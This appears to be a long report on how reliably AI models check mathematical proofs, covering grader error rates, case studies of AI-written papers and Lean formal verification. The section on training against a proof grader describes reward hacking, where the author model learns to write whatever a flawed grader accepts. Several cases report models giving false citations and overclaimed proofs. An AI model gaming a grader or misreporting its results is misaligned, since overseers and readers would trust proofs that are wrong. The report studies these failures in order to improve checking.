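| Grader | Solutions worth 5 or less that passed | Solutions worth 6 or 7 that failed | A pass multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their strict grader | 17.2% | 26.1% | 4.3 |
| Automatic grader by Luong and colleagues, with a reference solution | 31.7% | 6.2% | 3.0 |

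The strict grader put only 28.1 per cent of solutions in the right category, compared with 59.4 per cent for the other grader. A pass from the strict grader is still better evidence that a proof is correct, and a false rejection in a loop usually leads only to another round of work. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026) similarly found that, for code that draws diagrams, revision with an unreliable checker remained useful only if the checker seldom accepted too early and gave feedback the author could act on.

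### Training against a proof grader

Some developers also use a grader's score as the reward when they train the author model. Training repeats the selection over thousands of proofs and changes the author model, so it starts to write whatever the grader tends to accept.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) isolates the problem in an artificial task. A model has to produce twelve digits by applying a rule, but the checker looks only at the last two. A response with ten wrong digits and the right last two gets the same reward as a correct response, so training does not favor the correct one. The paper proposes auditing some responses for actual correctness and using the results in training. For proofs in ordinary language, an expert would have to do the auditing.

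With formal proofs, a grader's drift can be measured because Lean can check every verdict. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) describes a prover trained partly on rewards from a model that predicted Lean's verdicts. With the main version of this evaluator, Lean still supplied about 43 per cent of the rewards, and the prover ended slightly ahead of two provers trained on Lean's verdicts alone. By step 250, however, two weaker evaluators were accepting 74.1 and 99.6 per cent of the invalid proofs. Miss rates measured before training would not have predicted this.

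The published results look better for proofs in ordinary language. *QED-Nano* (2026) trained a small proof-writing model, using GPT-OSS-20B with a marking rubric as the judge. The training reward rose, and so did the model's scores on two separate proof benchmarks, which suggests that the model learned more than how to score well with the judge. But the reward and the benchmark scores may not have risen by the same amount, and part of the increase in reward could still reflect the judge's mistakes.

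### A referee held back until the end

Stroebl and colleagues kept a second set of tests out of the loop, and only this let them see how many wrong programs had passed the first set. A proof-writing system can do the same with a final referee whose objections never reach the author. The revisions and the selection of drafts will then not have favoured texts that this referee happens to accept.

The simplest way to recheck a revised proof is to have the same model read the finished text several more times. This removes the advantage a proof gains from passing earlier readings by chance. It would have exposed the proof that passed only six of 20 new readings, but it can't catch errors that the model almost never detects.

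A different referee can help catch those errors only if it has different weaknesses. In the mixed example, adding one final reading by a second referee, with the same error rates but misses unrelated to the first's, raises the chance that an accepted proof is correct from 31 to 57 per cent. If both referees miss the same errors, the final reading adds nothing. *Theorist Toolbox* describes the extreme case, in which the author and the checker both accept a flawed lemma and the flaw goes undetected.

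*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) gives one reason to choose a referee from another model family. Its grader, built on OpenAI's o3, misgraded 28.9 per cent of o3's own proofs by more than a point, compared with 23.3 and 16.9 per cent for proofs by two other models. This result is only suggestive, because o3's proofs may have been harder to grade and the grader was too harsh about as often as it was too generous.

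The measured share of wrong proofs can depend considerably on who grades them. When Dang and colleagues ran the Huang and Yang code, it returned 15 proofs, and the automatic grader gave 14 of them full marks. When human experts graded the output in Luong and colleagues' test, at least 21 of 28 accepted proofs fell short. Dang and colleagues used the default settings instead of up to 100 runs, and the default settings should produce fewer wrong proofs. But the automatic grader also runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the code's default model, and Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the grader misses some of the false acceptances the experts found.

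A final check keeps its value only if the system doesn't respond to a rejection by submitting another candidate to the same referee. Otherwise, flawed proofs get repeated chances to pass. A referee that misses 30 per cent of flawed proofs would pass at least one of ten candidates with different errors 97 per cent of the time. A system that can't use a new referee for every attempt should at least report how many candidates the final referee rejected.

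## What happened when model referees checked research papers?

Measuring a model referee's miss rate on new research papers is hard because experts would have to grade every paper it passes. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases, often reported by people who helped build the referee. The main exception is the second round of First Proof, in which outside mathematicians graded the AI proofs.

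### Twelve passes and a false claim

Every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is the image of a map from a modular curve. The map carries a standard differential on the elliptic curve to a multiple of a standard differential on the modular curve, and the multiplier is the Manin constant. Manin conjectured more than 50 years ago that this constant is 1 or −1 for one distinguished curve in each family of related curves. Chi, Liu and Nie (2026) prove the conjecture in *On the Manin Constant* with heavy use of AI, and an appendix describes how they checked the result.

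ChatGPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 first claimed to have settled the conjecture, but the authors found that they had proved only a weaker statement, that the constant divides the degree of the map. More prompting led to a proof that the constant divides 2. Two runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, accepted that proof, and its conclusion is now a step in the paper. After further prompting, the models proved the full conjecture.

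Chi then ran twelve separate checks on a cleaner version of the proof, using Codex with GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. All twelve reported no mistakes. Liu gave the proof to OSVerify, which searches for errors and judges them in separate model calls, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OSVerify found a false claim, that a certain power series attached to an elliptic curve over the p-adic numbers always has rational coefficients. The claim is false because the curve's equation may use p-adic numbers that are not rational. It affected three places in the proof, but OSVerify suggested a fix, and the theorem still held. A later run of OSVerify with GPT-6 Astra found nothing more.

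The accounts differ on some details. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* lists Claude Fable 5.1 among the models that ran the twelve checks. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* reports that human reviewers had also missed the mistake.

If each check had independently had a 30 per cent chance of missing this error, all twelve would have missed it about once in two million tries. Even with a 78 per cent chance, all twelve would have missed it only about 5 per cent of the time. Unless someone picked this case out of a great many, the two models must be likely to miss this error each time they read the paper. A thirteenth check of the same kind would probably have missed it too.

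OSVerify may have succeeded in this case because of its method or because GPT-5.6 Sol was better at detecting this error. The appendix reports no ordinary check with GPT-5.6 Sol, though one would have helped to separate these explanations. Comparing twelve checks with one is also misleading, because a single run of OSVerify contains many model calls.

One case also cannot show how often this happens. Cases in which a draft passes both kinds of check, or an ordinary check finds an error that OSVerify misses, are less interesting and so may be less likely to be reported. Liu also helped to develop OSVerify and is an author of all three accounts.

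The paper offers some support for the theorem beyond the passes. In the last step, Chi and colleagues rule out a constant of 2 in two different ways, so a mistake in one argument need not affect the other. But both arguments use the paper's main theorem about lifting maps between curves, and an error there could invalidate both.

### A repaired proof that was still broken

The false claim in the Manin paper could be repaired, but in a second case from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, an error broke the proof. Q. Tang wrote an AI-assisted manuscript on Kamnitzer's 2022 conjecture that two bases from representation theory, the Mirković–Vilonen basis and the theta basis, coincide. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and Codex reviewed it, but OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the draft, and three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify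 then found another error, and the proof failed again.

The second error may have been in the first draft, in which case OSVerify's first run had missed it or had not recognised how serious it was. Or GPT-6 Pro may have introduced it while repairing the first error. It is unclear from the published account which happened. Anyone designing a loop would need a better search of the whole proof to catch an old error, but would need to pay special attention to the passages the author has just changed to catch a new one.

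OpenAI's models wrote the draft, repaired it and carried out the three reviews that found nothing. Shared weaknesses are most likely to matter in this arrangement, although OSVerify may also have run on an OpenAI model. A broken proof leaves the conjecture unproved but doesn't refute it.

### Eleven preprints with mistakes

OSVerify, running on GPT-6 Astra, checked eleven OpenAI preprints, each claiming progress on a central problem, and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. The subjects included the Kakeya problem in four dimensions, distances between points in the plane and the geometric Langlands programme. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* reports that OpenAI's internal models had missed these mistakes and that human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions held after revision.

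These mistakes were therefore real but repairable. The rejections were correct judgements on the written proofs, but anyone who disbelieved a theorem because its proof was rejected would have been wrong eleven times, since the main conclusions were valid. A pipeline that discards rejected proofs would have lost those eleven results, but the same reports would have been useful in one that sends proofs back for revision.

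Neither account gives the number of objections OSVerify raised against these papers or the number experts dismissed. OSVerify could have found a mistake in all eleven papers even if nine out of ten of its objections to each were false. The reports on the Manin and Kamnitzer proofs don't count false objections either. OSVerify rejected few correct proofs in the graded collections, but the research cases don't show whether it did as well there. A fair test would include papers that experts had already found sound and report the number of objections to each paper.

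The eleven papers are also a poor guide to how common mistakes are in AI-written mathematics, because they were not chosen at random. The researchers were looking for problems of central importance, and proofs of ambitious results may be longer and harder to check than most. Had the sample been random, finding mistakes in all eleven would have suggested that at least three quarters of such papers contain one.

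There is less evidence about how reliable OSVerify's passes are. The researchers combined it with Rethlas, a system in which one model writes proofs and another checks them, and together they produced proofs of three previously open statements in relative Langlands duality. OSVerify passed the final versions, and human experts confirmed them. These results are encouraging, but the researchers chose which successes to report. The paper doesn't say whether OSVerify passed any other research proofs that experts later rejected.

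In a smaller example, a proof contained a mistake that was trivial to repair. Rethlas, without OSVerify, proved a statement about algebraic groups in 44 minutes. It requires its author model to quote every outside theorem in full, and the theorem it needed was in a copyrighted book. The model instead cited a survey by two of the book's authors, but the survey's version omits the assertion that the proof relies on. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* counts this as one small mistake in a correct proof. A specialist who knows the book can correct the reference at once, but a referee with only the survey would see a gap at a key step.

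### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with claimed progress on 372 problems. The eleven preprints appear to come from this release, since *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives the same reference for both. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the manuscripts cover about 9 per cent of them.

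Such a low share makes accurate checking important. Suppose the model had written a flawed proof for each of the other 3,600 or so problems. A check that missed only 1 per cent of those proofs would have added about 36 wrong results to the release, or roughly one for every ten results it contained.

OpenAI did not check all the manuscripts to the same standard. The Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45 per cent of the 722 manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code, which leaves nearly 400 without it. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI said in its notes that the degree of verification varied and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

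Lean can determine whether a formal proof is valid, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the one in the paper. People had already disputed whether the two matched for an earlier OpenAI result about the Navier–Stokes equations.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the first three manuscripts for errors less than 24 hours after the release. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), citing OpenAI's notice, reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and that the other two failed because they relied on a related construction. OpenAI attached an explanation of the gap to each.

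A wrong sign is among the most elementary errors, but here it was fatal to three manuscripts. The false claim in the Manin proof was harder to understand but easier to repair. The damage an error does depends on how the rest of the argument uses that step, so a referee has to trace this before calling the error minor. When papers build on one another, the referee also has to trace the error's effect on the other papers.

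OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts. 金融界 lists repairs to proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and a correction to an out-of-date citation. A corrected statement matters more than a corrected citation, because it may mean that the original theorem was false as written. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company tries to correct mistakes when it finds them and withdraws papers it can't repair.

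The withdrawals and revisions together affected 17 manuscripts, or 2.4 per cent of the release. This figure understates the error rate, because it counts only what people had found and OpenAI had acted on within the first few days. OSVerify's eleven out of eleven is biased the other way, because it comes from intensive checking of selected papers. The true share of manuscripts with a mistake could lie almost anywhere between the two figures, and the share with a fatal mistake is probably much lower.

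### First Proof, February 2026

For the first round of First Proof, eleven mathematicians released ten statements from their own research whose proofs they had not published. They let anyone attempt the proofs and did not grade the answers. Participants discussed correctness informally, and nobody could independently verify how much human help the models had received.

OpenAI shared ten proof attempts by an internal model. Six days later, it wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five were very likely correct. It had at first believed that its proof of Problem 2 was probably correct too, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and the community's analysis. OpenAI had used ChatGPT for verification, and for some problems people had chosen the best of several attempts, yet the submissions still included at least one proof that OpenAI later judged to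 be wrong.

Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, a research agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, a majority of expert assessors accepted six of its solutions. Aletheia's six are hard to compare with OpenAI's five because the amount of human help and the method of assessment were different in each case.

### First Proof, June 2026

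The second round was much stricter. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new research problems that the organisers gave to four AI systems, which worked without human help. About 30 specialists refereed the answers. Two or three read each answer without knowing which system had produced it, and editors then combined the reports into a single verdict.

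The referees' verdicts depended on how hard a proof's errors were to fix. A proof with a mistake or gap passed with minor revisions if the referee judged that a knowledgeable mathematician could fix the problem so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction. It needed major revisions if the approach looked sound but the repair would take significant work. The referees rejected a proof if they saw no clear way to save its strategy. A correct, comprehensible proof could receive nothing worse than minor revisions for poor writing or missing citations.

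Three of the systems were harnesses, programs that call existing models repeatedly. Castelvecchi (2026) explains in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that a harness typically has one chatbot check another's answer, often over several rounds. The fourth system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The table shows the counts of the editors' verdicts and the cost of each system's run.

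| System | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich, Aarhus) | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 submissions, 17 passed, including five rated essentially flawless. ProofCouncil has only nine entries because technical errors prevented it from answering Problem 6. Momus also had technical faults and relied mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its result is weak evidence about harnesses in general.

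The comparison between UCLA's harness and ChatGPT alone is more informative because both used GPT-5.5 Pro. The harness cost about 41 times as much and passed on the same five problems. ProofCouncil mainly used the same model but also consulted Gemini and Claude. It passed on six of the nine problems it answered, while ChatGPT passed on four of those nine, and it cost about 30 times as much as ChatGPT. The extra checking may have helped, but ProofCouncil also put far more computation into finding proofs, and a difference of two problems is small.

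These results don't give a miss rate for the harnesses' internal checks, because a harness could return an answer even after identifying it as incomplete. At least five of the 19 rejected submissions included an acknowledgment that the proof covered only part of the problem or had a gap.

#### The same false step in two systems

Problem 3 concerned weighted averages of independent random variables, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The task was to find the values of p for which the probability that the average is at least p is always at least p. UCLA's harness and ChatGPT on its own both relied on two lemmas, one comparing weighted averages with unweighted ones and the other giving an estimate for the unweighted case. Both attributed the lemmas to earlier papers that don't contain them.

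The referees found an explicit counterexample to the harness's comparison lemma. They pointed out that even a slightly weaker statement than ChatGPT's version would imply a form of a conjecture that is still open. The harness spent $637 on this problem without detecting that its lemma was false, and the same base model had used a similar lemma in its $16 attempt. ProofCouncil avoided the mistake and passed with a correct partial answer that the referees considered new.

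Other proofs also misused citations. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to a paper that contains no such result. On Problem 5, about the long-run behaviour of a random equation, it cited a real result but claimed that a property holds at every point, when the result gives it only at almost every point. The proof depended on that difference, and the editors thought a non-specialist would struggle to find the error. Abouzaid and colleagues say that the AI solutions often explained routine steps in great detail but covered the hardest ones only briefly.

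#### Where the human referees disagreed

The editors' summaries describe some disagreements, but none in which one referee would have passed a proof and another rejected it. For example, one referee considered ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 1 essentially flawless, and another wanted minor revisions.

The referees found it harder to decide between rejection and major revisions. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8 relied on a claim about matroids, for which it cited one source that proved only a special case and another that was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and had ideas for proving it, but agreed that a proof would take substantial work. They debated both verdicts, and the editors chose rejection. A referee placed ChatGPT's answer to Problem 10 between the same two verdicts, but in that case the editors chose major revisions.

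In both cases the experts agreed that an essential argument was missing, but they were unsure how much work it would take to supply it. A model referee has to make the same estimate when it labels an error "substantial" or "minor", and on research problems making that estimate can require new mathematics. A model's disagreement with an expert's label is therefore a weaker sign of failure here than a missed counterexample.

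### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Google DeepMind also used Aletheia in a study of 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that Aletheia solved four open problems autonomously, but doesn't give the number of wrong answers that had passed Aletheia's own check.

The low success rate alone makes such a search demanding for a model referee. Suppose Aletheia had written one answer to each problem and only those four were correct. For an accepted answer to be more likely right than wrong, a referee that passed all four could pass at most three of the 696 wrong answers, a miss rate below 0.6 per cent. At GPT-5.5's miss rate of 26.7 per cent on VerifierBench, about 186 wrong answers would pass. At the 17 per cent that remained after sixteen readings by GPT-5 mini on Hard2Verify, about 119 would pass.

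The actual numbers would depend on how often Aletheia declined to answer and how obvious its mistakes were. Experts would also have to check whether a correct answer was new. GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems in January 2026, and one of the problems turned out to have been a question in China's selection test for the 2012 olympiad. A referee that reads only the proof can't detect this, because the proof may be correct.

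## What does human peer review guarantee, and which of its safeguards does a model loop lack?

Referees of mathematics papers check less than the analogy between proof-checking loops and journals suggests, and much of the trust in published theorems comes from outside the referee's report. Designers often use this analogy to justify their loops. Huang and Yang compare the rewriting step to an author's answer to a mistaken referee, and Liu and colleagues compare the all-pass rule to the requirement that a paper satisfy every reviewer.

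### How referees check a proof

In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026), a forensic psychiatrist who has submitted papers to mathematics journals, reviews the research on mathematical refereeing. Editors of leading journals told Greiffenhagen in interviews that they first collect quick opinions on whether a paper is important. The later check for correctness is slow and guarantees nothing. Nathanson, writing in the *Notices of the AMS*, thought that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove describe how mathematicians accept much of their field's knowledge on testimony, without readers or referees checking every step. The American Mathematical Society's guidelines put the main responsibility for correctness on the author.

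Referees do not always check every line of a proof, partly because papers in some fields now routinely exceed a hundred pages. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, say that only the most important results reliably get a line-by-line check. For the rest, referees lean on a proof's "smell", an experienced reader's early impression of whether the argument is convincing. A clear account of where the difficulty lies and how the proof overcomes it makes a good impression. It also makes small errors less damaging, because a reader who knows the strategy can often correct a wrong sign.

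Looking for visible faults helps referees judge human-written proofs because authors with poor mathematical intuition tend to leave them. This connection is weaker in proofs written by language models, which Klowden and Tao warn can look flawless and still contain elementary mistakes. Referees who rely on visible faults will therefore probably do worse on AI-written proofs than their record on human papers suggests.

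An author's reputation can also mislead referees. Years after publishing a major paper, Voevodsky, a leading geometer, discovered that it rested on a false lemma. He concluded that people hardly ever check a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail.

Referees also disagree about what counts as a proof. Inglis, Mejía-Ramos, Weber and Alcock asked 109 research mathematicians in 2013 whether a short calculus argument was valid, and their answers were substantially divided. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did. Those who had accepted it usually kept their verdict after reading an objection from other mathematicians. The language models that Kim and Khashabi tested, by contrast, gave up correct answers too easily. Some of the disagreement between human referees comes from gaps that authors leave on purpose. Andersen interviewed mathematicians about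 their refereeing and found that referees limit some kinds of deliberate gap in published proofs.

### How many planted errors do reviewers find?

Medical journals have tested their reviewers more directly. In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper already accepted for publication, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The 221 who sent reports commented on an average of two weaknesses. Ten years later, Schroter and colleagues sent 607 reviewers for the same journal three papers, each with nine planted major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, about 30 per cent each time. Short training courses made little difference. If each reviewer had an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing each error, two reviewers together would miss about half.

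These figures can't serve as a miss rate for proofs, because reviewers of a clinical trial judge its design and statistics, and they may stop listing faults once they have enough reason to reject the paper. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment at mathematics journals, so it is unknown whether model referees miss more or fewer flawed proofs than journal referees do.

### The panel that could not certify Hales's proof

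According to the Kepler conjecture, no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid shops use to stack oranges. In 1998 Hales announced a proof of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. As Fukui recounts, a panel of referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for years, then reported that they were "99% certain" but could not check all the computations. The journal published the main paper in 2005 with that caveat. By then Hales had started Flyspeck, a project to write out the entire proof formally. Its members finished in August 2014.

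The 99 per cent expressed the panel's confidence and was not a measured rate, since the panel had no similar proofs on which to test itself. The referees neither passed nor failed the proof but named the part they could not check, a verdict that many model loops don't allow. A designer could add this option by having a model referee list the steps it did not verify, although the model might not identify those steps correctly.

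### Six safeguards compared

| Safeguard | At a journal | In a model loop |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of author and referee | Different people, though often from the same small field | Could have it, but many loops use one model for both |
| Specialist knowledge | An editor picks readers who know the area | Has much of it, with gaps |
| Accountability | The author's name is on the paper | Lacks it unless a person or company answers for the result |
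| The author's understanding | Authors can usually explain and defend their proofs | Has explanations, but they are weak evidence |
| An editor who settles disputes | Weighs the reports and can find another expert | Has a partial substitute in a voting rule or validator |
| Scrutiny by people who use the result | Strong for important results, weak for most | Lacks it until someone publishes the proof |

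**Independence.** A human referee did not write the proof and usually gains nothing from accepting it, though people in one field can share blind spots. Between the 1880s and the 1930s, the Italian school of algebraic geometry published celebrated work whose foundations later mathematicians judged unsound, and some of its theorems were false. Journals also try to keep authors out of decisions on their own papers. Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, appeared in 2021 in his own institute's journal. He is its chief editor, so a special committee that excluded him made the decision. Most mathematicians still don't accept the proof, because Scholze and Stix reported a gap that they thought no small change could repair. In a model loop, a fresh call to the author model has no stake in the proof but shares the author's weaknesses.

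**Specialist knowledge.** After Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, the referee Nick Katz exposed a gap by asking questions that few other people could have asked. Taylor and Wiles repaired it a year later. Current models have some knowledge of nearly every field, and many can search the literature, but some of what specialists know is not in print. Klowden and Tao note that mathematicians correct some published errors only by word of mouth. A model that looks up a lemma with such an error will find the published statement but not the correction.

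**Accountability.** Making referees sign their reports may not help. In the 1998 experiment, reviewers who had to sign found no more of the weaknesses than anonymous reviewers did. The author's accountability probably matters more, because a mathematician who publishes false theorems loses the trust of colleagues. A model has no reputation to protect, and nobody inside the loop takes responsibility for its proofs. Whoever releases them can do so, as OpenAI did when it withdrew three manuscripts.

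**The author's understanding.** In 2011, Nelson claimed to have proved that the Peano axioms, the standard rules of whole-number arithmetic, contradict one another. Other mathematicians pointed out a subtle flaw, and according to Klowden and Tao, Nelson readily accepted the objection and withdrew the claim. Nelson understood the argument well enough to see that the flaw was fatal. An author model can also explain its proof or concede an error on request, but it may do so whether or not the objection is correct. The person who releases an AI-written proof doesn't always understand it well enough to judge the objection instead, as the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis below illustrates.

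Referees sometimes disagree, as the first two did when the Royal Society began commissioning reports in the 1830s. An editor can then weigh the arguments, ask the author about one step, or send the paper to someone who knows the disputed method. In a model loop, a validator does part of this work when it judges a single objection, but it can't find a reader with expertise that no model has. The loop could pass disputes that need such expertise to a person.

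**Scrutiny after publication.** Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted it to a journal. Mathematicians accepted it after several teams checked the argument and filled in details in long written accounts. Most theorems get far less attention. Grear found that published mathematics is not notably freer of error than other fields, yet journals publish very few corrections to it, so readers who find a mistake may often leave no public record. Later work can still expose a false lemma, because the lemma may eventually contradict a known result. Reusing a lemma inside a loop tests it much less, because the later proofs assume it. A loop could test a lemma more directly by deriving its consequences and checking them in known cases.

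### Where models do better

Fukui submitted a sixty-page argument that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The journal returned it without a full review. A reviewer explained that such papers almost always contain a subtle mistake, and that few number theorists would agree to look for it. A model referee will read such a paper from anyone, as many times as the user wants.

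The reviewer had predicted an error from the record of earlier attempts, without looking for one, and was correct. When Fukui rewrote the argument in Lean with AI coding agents, one step failed because the paper had shown only that certain polynomials are not squares of polynomials, when it needed the stronger fact that they never take square values. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number.

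Models are also fast. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare a lemma on page 95 of a paper with the corresponding Lean code. The model found a discrepancy in 3 minutes and 24 seconds. They describe making such comparisons by hand as delicate and very time-consuming. They named the lemma in the prompt and said they were worried about it, so the model's task was easier than searching the whole paper.

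Researchers can measure a model referee's error rates before anyone relies on it by running it on hundreds of graded proofs, which no journal can do with its human referees. Editors can compare the reports on a paper, but Löwe has shown that they cannot tell from agreement between referees whether those referees judge correctness reliably.

### Cohn's objection

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, MIT mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) raises a problem that more accurate referees would not solve. He argues that academic mathematics aims at understanding and that answers are not its main value. "Technical debt" is a software engineering term for the later work that a shortcut creates.

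Cohn thinks current models are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. They often produce what the essay calls "math slop", meaning cryptic, poorly motivated arguments full of elaborate calculations and needless complications. Such a proof may be correct and contain important new ideas, but reading it carefully is slow and unpleasant. Human work often passes through a similar stage, but authors try not to leave it there. The community gives less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it, so few people have a reason to do the work.

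Cohn gives Mochizuki's papers on the abc conjecture as an example of that work failing. Other mathematicians have not been able to fully understand the proof, and even if it is valid, it has had little of the effect that a proof of the conjecture should have had.

The essay bears on checking, although it doesn't argue that AI-written proofs are usually wrong. Fewer people will carefully read or build on a proof that is unpleasant to read, and published mathematics depends on both activities to expose errors. Revision loops may make this worse, because an author model that adds explanation after every referee objection will produce a longer text without necessarily clarifying what confuses human readers. A second model could rewrite the accepted proof for people, but the new version would need its own check.

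Tao is more optimistic about what mathematicians could do with rough proofs. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, he agrees that AI-assisted proofs often lack the narrative that journals expect, but he would rather build new infrastructure for them than force them into journals. One of his suggestions is a library of automatically generated rough proofs that people refine.

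The people who build AI checkers go further. The start-up Math, Inc. has a system called Gauss that turns papers into Lean code. One proof it translated, about packing spheres in 24 dimensions and partly Cohn's own work, came to about 120,000 lines of Lean. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work* reports that the company's systems can find and correct minor errors in papers, and raises the prospect of AI overseeing all of mathematics. The company has a commercial interest in that future, but Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reaches a similar practical conclusion with no product to sell. Taylor uses Lean to improve research papers and gives instructions for verifying results that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow.

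Both examples rely on formal proof as well as on a model's reading, and the difference matters.

### What a formal proof guarantees

A small program called the kernel checks Lean proofs. Its verdict does not become unreliable when the AI system that wrote the proof is unreliable. Lean's creator, de Moura, writes in *Lean* that users need to trust only the kernel.

If the kernel works correctly, it never accepts an invalid proof of a given formal statement, even one written to deceive. It doesn't fill gaps, and a proof that fails on the first run will fail on every later run. However many humans or models read a proof, they can't guarantee this, because they may all overlook the same false step.

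The guarantee depends on the kernel, and Lean's kernel had a soundness bug, a fault that could let a false proof through. The main defence is to run the proof through other kernels written by different people. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs can still share faults, but a kernel is small enough for people to study closely. Some kernels also have a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

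Formal proof can also settle doubts that experts can't settle by reading. In December 2020, Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked the Lean community to check a central theorem of a new theory because he was not sure of his proof. A team led by Johan Commelin finished checking it in July 2022, with only minor corrections. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

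On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, written with Claude, consisted of more than 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. There was no paper, and Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument. Fukui reports that within a day other people had rebuilt the proof on their own computers and several independent checkers had accepted it. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its library then certified the result, although no referee had read the argument. Five days later someone released a version about 150 times shorter, and mathematicians have been working on a full explanation for human readers.

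### Does the formal statement match the paper?

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who works on formalisation, lists four questions to ask about any Lean proof. The first is whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper.

Buzzard gives a two-line Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The code compiles because the statement is well formed, but nobody could prove it, and that failure might expose the mistake. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept its proof.

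Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, in full generality, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that it did.

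Definitions can hide a mismatch between a text and its Lean formalization even when the formal statement looks right. Bastounis and colleagues give an example in which a text defines a number as the least natural number n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the least element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean accepts theorems about a number that doesn't exist under the text's definition.

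The amount of text to check can still be large. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. The Riemann hypothesis was a better case because experts had written and examined the formal statement years before the proof existed. Even so, an early version of that statement depended on the arbitrary value that Lean assigns to the zeta function at the point where it is undefined. If that value had been zero, the statement would have been trivially false.

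A model could do this checking, but its mistakes would then affect the result, as they do when it referees a proof. Meta announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. It had mainly used other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Lean users soon disputed the claim. One of them examined a book in which Meta counted 56 per cent of the target statements as formalised, and could not find any that had been formalised accurately. The kernel had accepted the proofs, but the AI checks had missed many incorrect statements. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that a large formalisation effort done poorly is likely to do lasting damage. This could happen, for example, if later proofs build on a faulty definition.

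A faithful statement may also answer a different question from the one people cared about. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett reports that OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow seems eligible for a million-dollar prize, but only through a controversial loophole.

### Does the formal proof match the written one?

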